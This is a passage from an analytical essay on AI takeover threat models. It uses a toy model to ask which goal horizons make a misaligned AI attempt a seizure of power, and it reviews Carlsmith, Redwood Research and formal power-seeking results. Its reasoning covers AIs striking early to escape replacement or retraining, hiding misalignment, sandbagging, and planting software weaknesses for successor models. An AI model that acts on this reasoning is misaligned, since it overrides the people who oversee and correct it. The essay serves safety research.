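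AI Impacts thinks an AI would find it hard to keep control of people it couldn't do without, because it would need cooperation from everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries, not just from a few people it had picked. Coefficient Giving likewise argues that an AI that compromises the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. Workers who can shut down a power station have bargaining power. Lee imagined a society in which people followed orders through earpieces, and hoped they wouldn't tolerate it.

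This bargaining power depends on people knowing who they work for and being able to act together. Someone who maintains a substation for ordinary wages may never find out that an AI now controls the company. Cotra also warns that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. An AI with a short horizon would have an easier task, since it would need fewer kinds of worker and would have to keep them obedient for only a year or two.

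### Waiting until people aren't needed

A patient AI can avoid this problem by waiting until the economy no longer needs people. In the essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, the hard part of killing humanity is automating the economy, because a coalition of AIs doesn't want to inherit an economy that has failed for lack of manual workers. Rival powers come to use robots in both their economies and their armies, and the AIs might start a war to keep them under pressure to automate. The AIs kill humanity only after this automation, as they do in AI 2027.

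People might do most of the preparation themselves. Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their work as soon as AIs can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay this by more than a couple of years. This weakens one of AI Impacts' more reassuring points, that people would easily notice an AI practising how to make chips or maintain a grid. If companies are using AIs for that work, people will see the practice and welcome it.

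As automation spreads, the machines would last longer without people, and the upper edge would rise until it disappeared once the machines were self-sufficient. People may not know exactly when that happens. Cotra expects a period when robots are everywhere but people still do a few tasks, and it isn't clear how replaceable those people are.

The delay is still useful, because it gives people time to discover that an AI is misaligned. They can watch for AIs taking steps to need people less, since an AI that tried to take over early would probably do this. Lee would extend the delay by not giving AIs control of weapons and other key infrastructure. Binder thinks it would be very hard to stop automation altogether, because any country that allowed it would be vastly richer within a few years, and he expects that some country eventually would allow it.

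## How wide is the dangerous band of horizons?

The lower edge of the band depends mostly on how long a seizure of power takes, and the upper edge on how much the AI can gain before its machines fail. This section illustrates how far apart the two edges are with a model made for that purpose, not a published one. Its numbers are invented, but the two that describe time fall within the ranges given earlier.

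Suppose an AI gets 1 unit a year of whatever it wants if it leaves things alone. It has one chance to seize power. The attempt takes half a year (*T* = 0.5), during which the AI gets nothing, and has an even chance of success (*p* = 0.5). If the AI wins, it gets 10 units a year (*k* = 10) for two and a half years (*L* = 2.5), until the machines fail three years after the attempt began, and nothing after that. If it loses, it gets nothing.

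An AI with a one-year cutoff gets 1 by leaving things alone. If it tries to seize power, it has an even chance of half a year at 10 per year, which is worth 2.5 on average. With a three-year cutoff, leaving things alone is worth 3 and trying to seize power is worth 12.5. With a twenty-year cutoff, leaving things alone is worth 20, but the attempt is still worth only 12.5 because it yields nothing after year three. By the earlier formulas, the dangerous band runs from *pkT*/(*pk* − 1), which is 7.5 months, to *pkL*, which is 12.5 years.

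An AI with a steady discount rate *r* prefers the seizure when

*pk*(e^(−*rT*) − e^(−*r*(*T* + *L*))) > 1.

The first term in the brackets is the value of holding power forever after victory. The second subtracts the part of that value the AI loses when the machines fail. The condition holds for discount rates between about 0.094 and 3.2 a year, which correspond to horizons of 10.6 years and 3.7 months.

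The band is wide in this example. Its upper edge is 20 times its lower edge with a cutoff and 34 times with discounting. For a cutoff, the ratio is (*pk* − 1) × *L*/*T*, so it depends on how long the machines last compared with the length of the fight, and on how much more than 1 the AI expects to get for each year it would otherwise have had.

The temptation is strongest at a cutoff of exactly three years, where the seizure is worth 4.2 times as much as leaving things alone. At a cutoff of ten years, the seizure is worth only 25% more, so a mild dislike of violence or a slightly better peaceful offer would lead the AI to decide against it. With discounting, the temptation peaks at a horizon of about 1.4 years, where the seizure is worth 2.9 times as much.

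If *pk* falls below 1.2, no cutoff makes the seizure worthwhile and the band disappears. With discounting, the threshold is about 1.7, so an AI with even odds of success would need a successful seizure to bring more than about 3.4 times its present income. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that *k* could be small, since the benefits of taking over may shrink relative to those of compromise as takeover gets easier.

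### Acting now or waiting

The model has so far given the AI one chance, now or never. An AI that expects better chances later has a third choice.

Suppose AIs will become self-sufficient in ten years. An AI that waits until then gets 1 a year in the meantime. Its takeover attempt still takes half a year and has even odds of success, but this time the machines never fail, so a victory is permanent. For an AI with a thirty-year cutoff, waiting is worth 107.5, compared with 12.5 for seizing power now and 30 for never seizing it.

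Waiting therefore lowers the upper edge of the band, from 12.5 years to 11 with a cutoff and from 10.6 years to 5.7 with discounting. The drop is larger with discounting because a discounting AI gives some weight to the endless gains after a later victory, even if its horizon is well short of ten years. If self-sufficiency were five years away instead of ten, the upper edge would be 7 years with a cutoff and 4.1 with discounting. If it were still ten years away but waiting improved the odds of victory from 50% to 90%, the discounting AI's upper edge would fall from 5.7 years to 4.7.

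AIs with horizons above the band's upper edge are still dangerous, because they would wait and then attempt a takeover. The band covers the AIs that would attempt one early, while they still depend on people.

The present chance to take over might also stay open for years. This makes no difference to an AI with a constant discount rate if its odds of success and its losses from trying never change. Saklakov (2026) explains in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* that such an AI faces the same choice every day, so it either acts at once or never does. Delay makes sense only if it improves the odds or reduces the losses.

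An AI that cares about everything up to a fixed date would behave differently. If the date is twelve years off, it does best to work peacefully for nine years and strike when three remain, which yields 21.5 instead of the 12.5 it would get by striking now. It saves the three years at the higher rate for the end because it doesn't care about the collapse that follows. So for a goal with a real deadline, such as a company's profits up to a certain year, the most dangerous period may be near the end. If the AI's cutoff instead always stayed twelve years away, the best time to strike would always look nine years off, and it might put off striking forever.

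### The risk of being replaced

Waiting appeals to an AI only if it expects to be around later with the same goals. Replacement risk is the yearly chance that an AI is retrained, retired or overtaken by a rival before it meets its goals. In the model, an AI that is replaced stops benefiting from waiting or from leaving things alone. An AI that starts to seize power escapes this risk, because its developers no longer decide what happens to it unless it loses.

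The AI with the thirty-year cutoff would wait if its position were secure, and it would still wait if its risk of being replaced were 10% a year. Once the risk passes about 21% a year (a continuous rate of 0.24), the AI is so unlikely to last a decade that seizing power now becomes the better choice, even though the machines will fail in three years. An AI with a thousand-year cutoff tolerates more risk because it has more to gain from lasting victory, but it too would act now if the risk passed about 46% a year.

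Replacement risk therefore raises the upper edge of the band to include AIs that would otherwise have waited. If an AI with a cutoff can wait for self-sufficiency at year ten, the upper edge is 11 years with no replacement risk, 14 years at 10% and 80 years at 30%. The lower edge hardly moves, because an AI that cares only about the next few months is unlikely to be replaced in that time.

If self-sufficiency never came, a much smaller risk would be enough to remove the band's upper edge. At a risk of 8% a year, an AI left alone can expect about 12 more years of work, however long its horizon, which is less than the 12.5 it would get from the seizure. An AI with an unlimited horizon would then have the same reason to act as one with a three-year horizon.

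Human caution could raise the risk. Saklakov also models the humans in charge, who shut an AI down first if they expect it to gain from attacking them. If both sides understand this, peace is stable only if the AI would lose by fighting. Suspicion raises replacement risk, which gives patient AIs a reason to attack early, which justifies the suspicion. This assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. In practice, developers may not know that an AI is misaligned, and they would retire it anyway because they had a better model.

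The AI's choice depends on the risk it expects, whether or not it is right. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) similarly argues that an AI that behaves well in training to protect its goals has to expect the threat of modification to end at some point. It would be unlikely to learn this by trial and error during training, so it would have to work it out by reasoning or assume that no pressure lasts for ever. An AI that wrongly thought it was about to be replaced might attack with almost no chance of success, while one that wrongly thought itself secure might wait until it was replaced.

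### Would a successor share the AI's goals?

Replacement matters less to an AI if its successor wants the same things. In Carlsmith's example of three generations of models, GPT-6 can't escape, but GPT-8 can two years later. GPT-6 won't be the one to act, so it can benefit from waiting only through its successors.

One possibility is that GPT-6 shapes the goals of GPT-7. Companies already want AIs to do AI research, so GPT-6 may well help train GPT-7. Carlsmith doubts that this is enough. GPT-6 would have to know how to instil its own goal, get the chance to do it, and avoid being caught or retrained, perhaps while doing its official work slightly worse than it could. GPT-7 would then have to do the same to GPT-8.

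The successors might also end up with similar values without any interference, since they would have similar designs and learn from similar data. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be at least closer to GPT-8's than to those of a given human. But different training could make the models differ from each other more than people usually do. If GPT-6 wants to produce some obscure data structure and GPT-8 wants to produce a slightly different one, GPT-6 may gain very little from having values closer to GPT-8's than to a human's.

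A third route is a bargain between AIs. GPT-6 could leave a hidden weakness in some software for GPT-8 to use, hoping that GPT-8 would share its winnings. But GPT-8 may not exist when GPT-6 has to decide, and it could keep everything once it had won. Yudkowsky has suggested that AIs could predict each other's reasoning well enough to make such bargains hold. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible mainly for AIs vastly more capable than people, not for the somewhat superhuman ones that would come first.

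The model gives an idea of how similar successive AIs' goals would need to be. Suppose a new AI replaces the old one every year and has some chance of sharing its goal, and otherwise the goal is lost. For the AI with the thirty-year cutoff to wait ten years for self-sufficiency, that chance has to be at least 78% at each replacement. For the AI with the thousand-year cutoff, it has to be at least 54%.

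An AI has more reason to wait for a successor to act when fewer model generations separate them. Suppose GPT-6 could make a risky takeover attempt and expects each new model to have a 70% chance of sharing its predecessor's goal. GPT-8 then has a 49% chance of sharing GPT-6's goal. If both attempts would win the same prize and GPT-6 doesn't mind a two-year delay, it does better to act itself only if its chance of success is more than about half of GPT-8's.

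Sharing a goal is also a matter of degree. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants paperclips and expects training to turn it into one that wants blue paperclips. The later AI would use some of its resources for paint but would still make a lot of paperclips, so the earlier one might be willing to let it take over. Other changes would be worse for the earlier AI's goal. Carlsmith compares training to a person stacking bricks in a desert for a million years, hooked up to a machine that adjusts their brain whenever a brick goes on well or badly. Someone who agreed to this to win prize money for charity might come out caring mostly about bricks.

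An AI that expects this sort of change has less reason to be patient even if nobody ever retires it. The pressure to act early is therefore weaker the better a model's goals survive further training and the more they resemble the next model's goals, both of which researchers could investigate. But similarity also gives an AI a reason to help its successors take over, by hiding its own misalignment or weakening security for them. Similar goals would make a premature attack by GPT-6 less likely and a well-prepared one by GPT-8 more likely.

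Fast replacement has mixed effects too. If a developer retires its models every few months, each one has less time to plot. But a model that has long-term goals and doesn't trust its successors to pursue them has a reason to attempt a takeover before it is replaced. Such attempts would probably be weak, since the AIs would have had little time to prepare.

### How each input moves the edges

The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed. The last four rows add the option of waiting for self-sufficiency.

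| Change to the model | Band with a sharp cutoff | Band with a steady discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 months to 12.5 years | 3.7 months to 10.6 years |
| Seizure takes 1 month | 1.3 months to 12.5 years | 19 days to 11 years |
| Seizure takes 2 years | 2.5 to 12.5 years | 1.4 to 8.6 years |
| Machines last 6 months after it | 7.5 months to 2.5 years | 4.7 months to 1.5 years |
| Machines last 6 years after it | 7.5 months to 30 years | 3.7 months to 26 years |
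| Chance of success is one in five | 1 to 5 years | 9 months to 2.7 years |
| Gain is threefold | 1.5 to 3.8 years | none |
| Gain is a hundredfold | 6.1 months to 125 years | 1.5 months to 123 years |
| Self-sufficiency at year 10 | 7.5 months to 11 years | 3.7 months to 5.7 years |
| Self-sufficiency at year 5 | 7.5 months to 7 years | 3.7 months to 4.1 years |
| Year 10, with 10% yearly replacement risk | 7.4 months to 14 years | 3.7 months to 10 years |
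| Year 10, with 30% yearly replacement risk | 7.3 months to 80 years | 3.5 months to 78 years |

A two-year cutoff lies inside the band in every row except the one where the seizure itself takes two years. A two-year horizon with discounting lies inside it in every row except the two where the machines fail within six months or the gain is only threefold. Horizons of a few weeks are mostly too short to fall in the band, and its upper end varies enormously. These comparisons cover only the values in the table, and several changes that make a seizure less worthwhile could together close the band. For example, a one-in-five chance of a threefold gain isn't worthwhile at any horizon.

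The best evidence is about how long the machines would last, because engineers know how often processors fail. Estimates of how long a takeover would take and when AIs would become self-sufficient rest only on the scenarios and personal judgments described earlier. Replacement risk depends partly on developers, who could say how often they retire models, but whether a successor keeps its predecessor's goals is largely unknown.

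Nothing comparable exists for *p* and *k*, which have the largest effect. The chance of success depends on how capable the AI is and how good its opponents are. The gain depends on what the AI wants and what it already has. An AI that people already supply generously might gain hardly anything.

The gain also depends on how many others share the victory. Carlsmith describes an AI at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. By then many AIs with different values will be competing for power, and this one may end up with little or nothing. That would lower *k* for waiting, and acting alone early might look better by comparison, if it had any real chance of success.

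### Formal results on discounting and power

Mathematicians and philosophers have proved several results about when agents seek power. None of these results includes a dangerous band of horizons, mainly because they leave out damage that comes after a victory.

The best known come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states, such as positions in a video game, and collects a reward in each one, with later rewards discounted. They define the power of a state as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. To find out what most goals favour, they take a set of rewards, shuffle it among the states in every possible way, and count how often each action is best.

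One of their theorems holds at every discount rate. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, the first action is best for at least as many of the shuffled goals as the second. For example, going into a room with more exits usually beats going into a similar room with fewer.

The copy has to match in timing as well as in shape, and most seizures of power don't meet this condition. A seizure begins with a period of fighting that peaceful work doesn't include, so the options after a seizure contain no exact copy of the peaceful ones. The theorem therefore can't be used to compare the two choices, whatever the discount rate.

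Turner and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents that don't discount and care only about their long-run average reward. These agents tend to end up wherever there are more states to settle in. Being shut down is a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is best for most goals. In Pac-Man, a player who turns left into a ghost reaches only one final screen, while one who turns right can still reach thousands of situations. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents that discount very little will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

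An agent that cares only about the long run ignores the delay in seizing power, so the lower edge of the band is no obstacle to it. But a takeover after which the machines fail for good leaves the agent in a state it can't escape, as being switched off does, so the reasoning that leads most such agents to avoid being switched off would also lead them to avoid this kind of takeover. The theorem is therefore consistent with the dependence argument at the longest horizons. The conjecture about gathering resources is most convincing for takeovers that leave the economy running.

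In between, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that the discount rate can change which action from a given state brings more power. It suggests that impatient agents may tend to collect short-term power and patient ones long-term power. This is close to the reasoning behind the band, since a destructive seizure adds to an AI's power for a few years and then removes it. But the result concerns states in general, and doesn't establish which horizons would make an AI attack people or how common those horizons are.

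Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about real AIs from theorems of this sort. One objection is that they mostly concern avoiding shutdown, while the worry is that AIs will permanently disempower humanity. Another is that an AI acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them, and nobody has shown that training produces goals as if by shuffling.

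Thorstad also describes a variation he calls Dreamland. Suppose the AI can enter, but never leave, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways. By the theorem's logic, most goals would favour going there because it has so many options. If that is right, people could make AIs safe by offering them a Dreamland. But if a clever AI would see that all these states are much the same, counting states isn't a good way to predict what AIs will do, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

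The band is calculated from what one AI with a given goal would gain, so these objections don't affect the calculation, only how often it would apply. If few of the goals produced by training make *k* large, few AIs will be in the band, whatever their horizons.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the step-by-step rewards and the discount rate. The agent makes a branching series of choices that ends in a final outcome, and it may value the possible outcomes in any way. It has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or make them more or less likely. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer a position that offers every possibility another does and more. If the extra possibilities extend in every direction, the agent will almost certainly prefer the more powerful position, and it will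 accept some risk to get there.

Many real choices don't fit this pattern. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what randomly chosen goals will favour. For example, an agent that is happy with nearly every outcome prefers the ability to rule out any one outcome, so that it can avoid the one bad result, while an agent that is happy with almost none prefers the ability to make any one outcome more likely.

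A destructive takeover raises a similar difficulty. It lets an AI do much more for a few years and nothing afterwards, while peaceful work lets it do less in the near term and more in the long term. Neither option allows everything the other does. Whether the takeover looks like a gain in power depends on when the AI wants its results, and a theory can't settle that without information about the AI's goals.

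Tarsney finds that power becomes a better guide to what an AI will do when the AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost anything helps with nearly any goal. The exceptions are AIs that already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. He leaves open how likely an AI would be to try if its odds were poor and failure would do it serious harm, which may be the position of an AI in the band. Such an AI also wouldn't have near-absolute power in this sense if it couldn't keep its own machines running.

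The closest published model to the one above is Saklakov's. In it, an AI earns the same reward at every step while it runs, and people shut it down with a fixed probability at each step. The AI can accept a one-time loss to take control, after which nobody can shut it down. Taking control always works but never increases its reward per step, so the AI gains only protection from shutdown.

This produces a single threshold of patience. If the chance of shutdown at each step is *q* and taking control means giving up only the reward from the step it takes, an AI prefers to take control when its discount factor is above (1 − √*q*)/(1 − *q*). At a 1% chance of shutdown, the threshold is 0.91, which is a horizon of about 11 steps. At the same risk, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up as much as 49 steps' reward to be safe from shutdown. One with a factor of 0.5 wouldn't take control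 even if its chance of shutdown at each step were 50%.

Saklakov also claims more broadly that a misaligned AI with almost any goal will be driven to take control, citing Turner and colleagues. The threshold claim is more careful, because an impatient AI in the same model leaves people in charge.

The dangerous band in this model has a lower edge but no upper one, because nothing goes wrong after the AI takes control. Suppose instead that the AI's machines fail for good 50 steps after it takes control, with the chance of shutdown still 1% and the cost still zero. A very patient AI can expect about 100 steps of work if it leaves people in charge, so it prefers to do that. An AI with a horizon of 20 steps still prefers to take control, since it cares little about what happens after step 50. Taking control is now worthwhile only for horizons between about 12 and 34 steps. The band appears even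 though taking control gives the AI no extra resources, because it protects the AI from people until the machines fail.

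## Would an AI inside the band try to take over, or settle for less?

An AI whose goal horizon falls inside the band could gain power in time for it to be useful. Whether it would fight for that power also depends on how much more it could achieve with the power than without it. Carlsmith treats this as a separate condition, ambition, which an AI meets if its goals would benefit greatly from very large amounts of power. Of two AIs with a two-year horizon, one that wants as many paperclips as the world's factories could make has more to gain from power than one that wants three.

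Carlsmith thinks people often move too quickly from the claim that power would help with most goals to the claim that an AI will try to get it. Seeking power has downsides and may not work. A billion dollars would help most people, and many would cross the street to pick up a cheque for that amount, but few try to start a billion-dollar company. An AI that people can still contain has to win power against resistance, so its position is more like that of someone trying to start the company.

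### How good the odds would have to be

The less ambitious an AI is, the higher its chance of success has to be before a takeover attempt makes sense. Suppose an AI with a three-year horizon wants to make at least one paperclip, and there is a 99% chance that people will let it. A failed takeover attempt would leave it with none. Trying to seize power is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99%.

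Now suppose an AI with the same horizon wants as many paperclips as possible. A successful takeover would stop its work for six months and then let it work ten times as fast. Working peacefully would get it three years' worth of paperclips and winning would get it 25 years' worth, so a 12% chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. If failure were as bad for the AI as losing ten years' worth of paperclips, it would need a 37% chance.

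A modest goal can still justify a long-shot takeover attempt if the AI's peaceful option is worth nothing to it. Carlsmith mentions an AI that wants at least one paperclip but has no chance to make any during its episode. A 1% chance of getting one later is better than none, so this AI might work towards a takeover at odds that an AI with much larger ambitions but a better peaceful option would refuse.

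Nobody knows how ambitious AIs will be. Carlsmith lists three reasons people give for expecting ambition: people have ambitious goals and will pay for AIs that pursue them, some think humanity needs such AIs to deal with the risks of AI, and training might favour ambitious goals, because an AI that wants power later has a reason to score well now. He finds it far from obvious that goals will require large amounts of resources by default, and says it isn't even clear whether "cure cancer" counts as ambitious. The goals most likely to fall in the band may include both ambitious and modest ones. Finishing a bridge in three years takes a limited amount of steel and labour, but a company's profits over three years have no natural limit.

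### Wanting power and fighting for it

Thorstad thinks the usual argument for AI takeover conflates claims of very different strength. It is easy to show that power would help agents with many different goals, harder to show that most of them would pursue it, and harder still to show that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To take over, an AI would have to care so little about such things that it would accept humanity's ruin to gain power.

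A misaligned AI wouldn't necessarily be willing to disempower people. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to make an AI willing. It might see far too little wrong with disempowering people, or it might want something else so much that the desire outweighed the wrong.

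Thorstad doubts that training will produce either. Many known cases of badly learned goals involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave moral reasons.

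This exchange is good evidence that language models understand what would be wrong with such a plan. It is weaker evidence of what they would do, because a model gives up nothing by answering a hypothetical question, and a misaligned AI would have good reason to give the same answer. Redwood Research reports that current models often play down problems in their own work, though they could presumably explain why that is wrong. But hiding a flaw in software is much less extreme than overthrowing a government, and Thorstad's demand for evidence about the cases in between is reasonable.

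Scruples might restrain an AI in the band more than a stronger or more patient one. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that an AI with many ways of taking over could probably find one that its scruples didn't rule out. If it could win only by particular means, such as lying or hacking into data centres, fairly crude training against those means might be enough. An AI that has to win within a year or two has fewer routes, so its scruples can more easily rule them all out.

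Tarsney doubts that the usefulness of power predicts much in a world where nobody can hope for near-absolute power, but he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is more than enough to worry about. The sceptics' case is a good reason not to assume that an AI in the band would attack, but it doesn't show that such an AI would be safe.

### Getting rich peacefully

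An AI could also get much of what it wants by working and trading. A commenter on Carlsmith's framework points out that almost nobody fully shares anyone else's values, so if differing values were enough to cause violent attempts to take over the world, such attempts would be much more common. AIs might instead accumulate most of the world's wealth lawfully. The commenter considers this much less bad than a violent takeover, but others who replied were still alarmed by it.

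Getting rich by trading takes time, so it is a better alternative to takeover for patient AIs than for impatient ones. Suppose that peaceful trade lets an AI double its income every year in the earlier model, with even odds, a tenfold gain and machines that fail at the end of year three. Over three years, the AI gets 7 by trading and 12.5 on average by attempting the seizure. Over four years, it gets 15 by trading, while the seizure still yields 12.5 on average. The upper edge of the band falls from 12.5 years to about three years and eight months, but an AI with a two-year horizon would still do better to attempt the seizure.

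Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, also finds that a lot depends on patience. He models a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people and wants something they own, such as zinc. If people lose less by punishing theft than by allowing it, they will punish it, and the AI will expect this and buy the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival that takes less. Even if they can't leave, a patient AI will take only part of what they produce, because people with nothing left would stop producing.

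How patient an AI must be to settle for less depends on how much it could take at once. Suppose it could seize goods worth 100 and wreck the economy, or take 20 a year indefinitely. Any AI with a cutoff of less than five years would seize everything. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish or escape the AI and that the AI has no patience. An AI in the lower part of the band may be impatient enough to meet the last condition.

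Thompson also suggests that people dealing with an AI that has no long-term stake in humanity could threaten to produce only what they need to survive. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it would have to pay for them in advance and wait for delivery. An AI with a two-year horizon could wait for a harvest, but probably not for a new chip factory.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is more pessimistic about bargains. He uses a standard model of war in which fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer. Wars happen when the sides misjudge each other or can't trust each other to keep the deal. Goldstein thinks both problems are especially likely between AIs and people, partly because it is hard to measure what AIs can do or to understand how they work. A short horizon would probably make the lack of trust worse,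 because an AI that doesn't care what happens after two years has little to lose by breaking a promise near the end of that period.

### AIs that want to score well

Redwood Research analyzes a family of AIs it calls fitness-seekers, which want to do well in training and testing in some sense. Reward-seekers are the best-known kind. Others might want training to reinforce each of their actions, or want developers to choose them for deployment.

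Many of these AIs would be easy to satisfy. If an AI wants a high score, developers can give it one using almost no resources, so it doesn't need to control the world. Such AIs also have little loyalty to their own copies. An AI that cared only about the reward for its current action would have to take over in a single step, which Redwood Research considers close to impossible.

Most fitness-seekers can't wait, so they are likely to reveal their misalignment at first, but people may not react. Redwood suspects the misbehaviour might never look serious enough to make developers stop, and much of the danger it describes arises when developers already know that their AIs are probably misaligned.

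Most reward-seekers have horizons below the band because their episodes are short, but one whose episode lasted a year might be inside it. A deployment influence-seeker, Redwood's term for an AI that wants to be the one doing the work after release, might be inside it too. It is the least reassuring of these AIs because it may hide its own misbehaviour and that of other copies so that developers don't withdraw the model, and because satisfying it could require large concessions if it wants the most important work. Even so, Redwood doubts that this goal is clearly ambitious enough to motivate disempowering all of humanity.

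Redwood's reply to these reassurances is outcome enforcement, the use of force to secure even a modest goal. An AI that wants only a high score compares its chances of getting one by trusting people and by using force. If people are 99% likely to give it the score, force is the better choice only if it is almost certain to work. If they are 60% likely, force needs only a little more than a 60% chance of working, plus a margin for any dislike the AI has of the methods.

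The AI might well come to see people as less reliable. Redwood expects people to be unpredictable, especially if advanced AI is upsetting the balance of power. It finds it hard to imagine that AIs with longer-term versions of these goals would trust people to respect their interests after building far more powerful successors. This applies particularly well to AIs in the band. Relying on a promise of reward at the end of a ten-minute task takes little trust, but a developer might lose interest in keeping a promise that covers the next two years.

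The AI's chance of winning could rise as well. If earlier AIs had done work that looked good but wasn't, developers might no longer understand their own project, and an AI could take control by quietly steering it. Redwood shares some of the scepticism about whether wanting a high score could directly motivate an AI to take over the entire world, and isn't sure that AIs capable of this would still be fitness-seekers. Outcome enforcement is therefore mainly a danger from very capable AIs. In the nearer term, an ambitious AI in the band is more worrying because it might attack at much worse odds.

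### Attempts by AIs that can't wait

A patient AI has good reason to avoid a failed takeover attempt. Carlsmith points out that if people caught an AI plotting, they could show others a real example and study how it arose. He thinks AIs that scheme for power might therefore avoid any misbehaviour until they are extremely confident of getting away with it, a confidence that could be hard to reach while people are setting traps for them.

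This matters less to an AI with a two-year horizon, because people would use much of what they learned against later AIs. Such an AI also can't wait many years for better odds, so its attempt is likely to be early and badly prepared.

Whether early takeover attempts are good for people depends on how people respond to the first failure. Suppose that a series of AIs each make one attempt with a 10% chance of success. If people change nothing, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. If the first failure persuades developers to stop and fix the problem, the risk stays close to 10%. Either case is better than facing one patient AI that waits until it has a 90% chance. The chance of success would probably rise with each attempt as AIs improved, which makes an early response more valuable.

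An open attempt to seize power would be much harder to dismiss than cheating on a coding test, but the first attempts may be less dramatic. Carlsmith notes that AIs might start by seeking somewhat more freedom, more resources or a better chance of survival. Developers could easily treat such an incident as a fault to correct. Redwood warns that a developer who keeps training against the misbehaviour it sees, and carries on, may end up with an AI that misbehaves more patiently. The developer's response to the early warnings would then have helped to produce an AI that doesn't give them.

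A failed attempt can also do great harm. An AI in a hurry can't rely on slow methods such as winning over politicians or buying up companies, so it may choose faster and more violent ones. It might also hold some territory or infrastructure long enough to ruin it before people regained control.

On balance, impatience probably makes permanent AI rule less likely and a terrible but recoverable disaster more likely. That is an improvement over an equally misaligned AI that waits, but much less comforting compared with an AI whose horizon is too short for it to attempt a takeover.

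### Giving the AI what it wants

If an AI's wants are easy to satisfy, people could satisfy them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers find out which unintended preferences an AI has and satisfy the ones that need few resources, as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously.

The essay compares these wants to hunger, which isn't a noble motive but is compatible with being a good person. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that nobody has to. Hunger can make a dog more obedient while its trainer is watching, but more likely to ignore the trainer when it is out of sight or has found a spilled bag of food. Much of the safety research that people want from AIs is similarly hard to supervise, because people can't easily check whether it is any good.

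In the essay's example, an AI wants a reward of 1 and wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of getting 0 in exchange for anything else. Developers give it the 1 after every task unless they catch it undermining them, and add a small bonus for good work. In theory, it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were greater than about 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep giving it the 1. If it were 90% confident, it would need a chance of success above about 89%, but if it were only 50% confident, a 50% chance would be enough.

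The proposal works much less well for an ambitious AI. In the earlier model, an AI with a three-year cutoff would need about 4.2 times its present income to find peace as attractive as a takeover attempt with even odds of success and a tenfold gain. A developer might be able to provide that for one AI. If victory would bring a thousandfold gain, the AI would need more than 400 times its present income. The short horizon does help in one way, because developers would have to keep up the payments for only three years.

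Some wants are also harder to satisfy than they look. An AI might want reward only because it leads to power later, or want influence over the models that a company deploys. Satisfying an AI's modest wants could even make it more dangerous if it also had ambitious ones. Redwood imagines an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and misaligned. Once the easy wants are satisfied, the ambitious ones would have most of the influence over what it does, though it would still risk losing its payments if people caught it acting on them.

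The AI also has to believe the promise and judge its own odds correctly. Developers have so much control over what an AI believes that it might reasonably suspect them of deceiving it, particularly if they would soon no longer need its trust. Redwood adds that today's AIs often confidently take on tasks they can't reliably finish. An AI that similarly overrated its chances might attempt a takeover even though the payments were the better deal.

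Finding out what an AI wants may be the biggest obstacle at present. Redwood's essay describes an informal test in which its author asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to explain the Stamp Act of 1765. The author offered the model a choice between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one trial it reluctantly chose the donation, and in another it wouldn't choose either. It generally denied having such hidden preferences. The denial could be true, or the model could have thought such preferences were shameful.

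Satisfied AIs might also work less hard. Redwood thinks a little extra training could fix this, but the training might make the AI harder to satisfy. Redwood also doesn't expect the method to work on AIs vastly more powerful than humanity unless they are mostly aligned anyway.

The method has another drawback, particularly for impatient AIs. If satisfied AIs stop misbehaving, people lose some of the real examples that might have convinced them of the danger and helped researchers develop remedies. Redwood considers this a significant loss but thinks the benefits of satisfying early AIs are greater. Even if they weren't, the essay wouldn't recommend deliberately raising the near-term risk to collect warnings.

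## Which horizons does training reward?

How many AIs will have intermediate goal horizons depends on how developers train them. Rewards have the most direct effect on what an AI comes to care about, and they can be based only on things that have already happened.

### How a reward changes a model

For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use reinforcement learning tasks. A grader, typically a program or another AI, scores each attempt at a task, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (internal parameters). Some algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from those attempts if they all get the same score.

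Suppose a model finishes writing a program at noon, the grader scores it at one o'clock and the weights change at two. If the program crashes the next day, the crash has no effect on that update, so the reward gives the model no incentive to care about the next day. If caring led the model to spend time on safeguards the grader ignored, and it did the rest of the task worse as a result, training would push against that concern.

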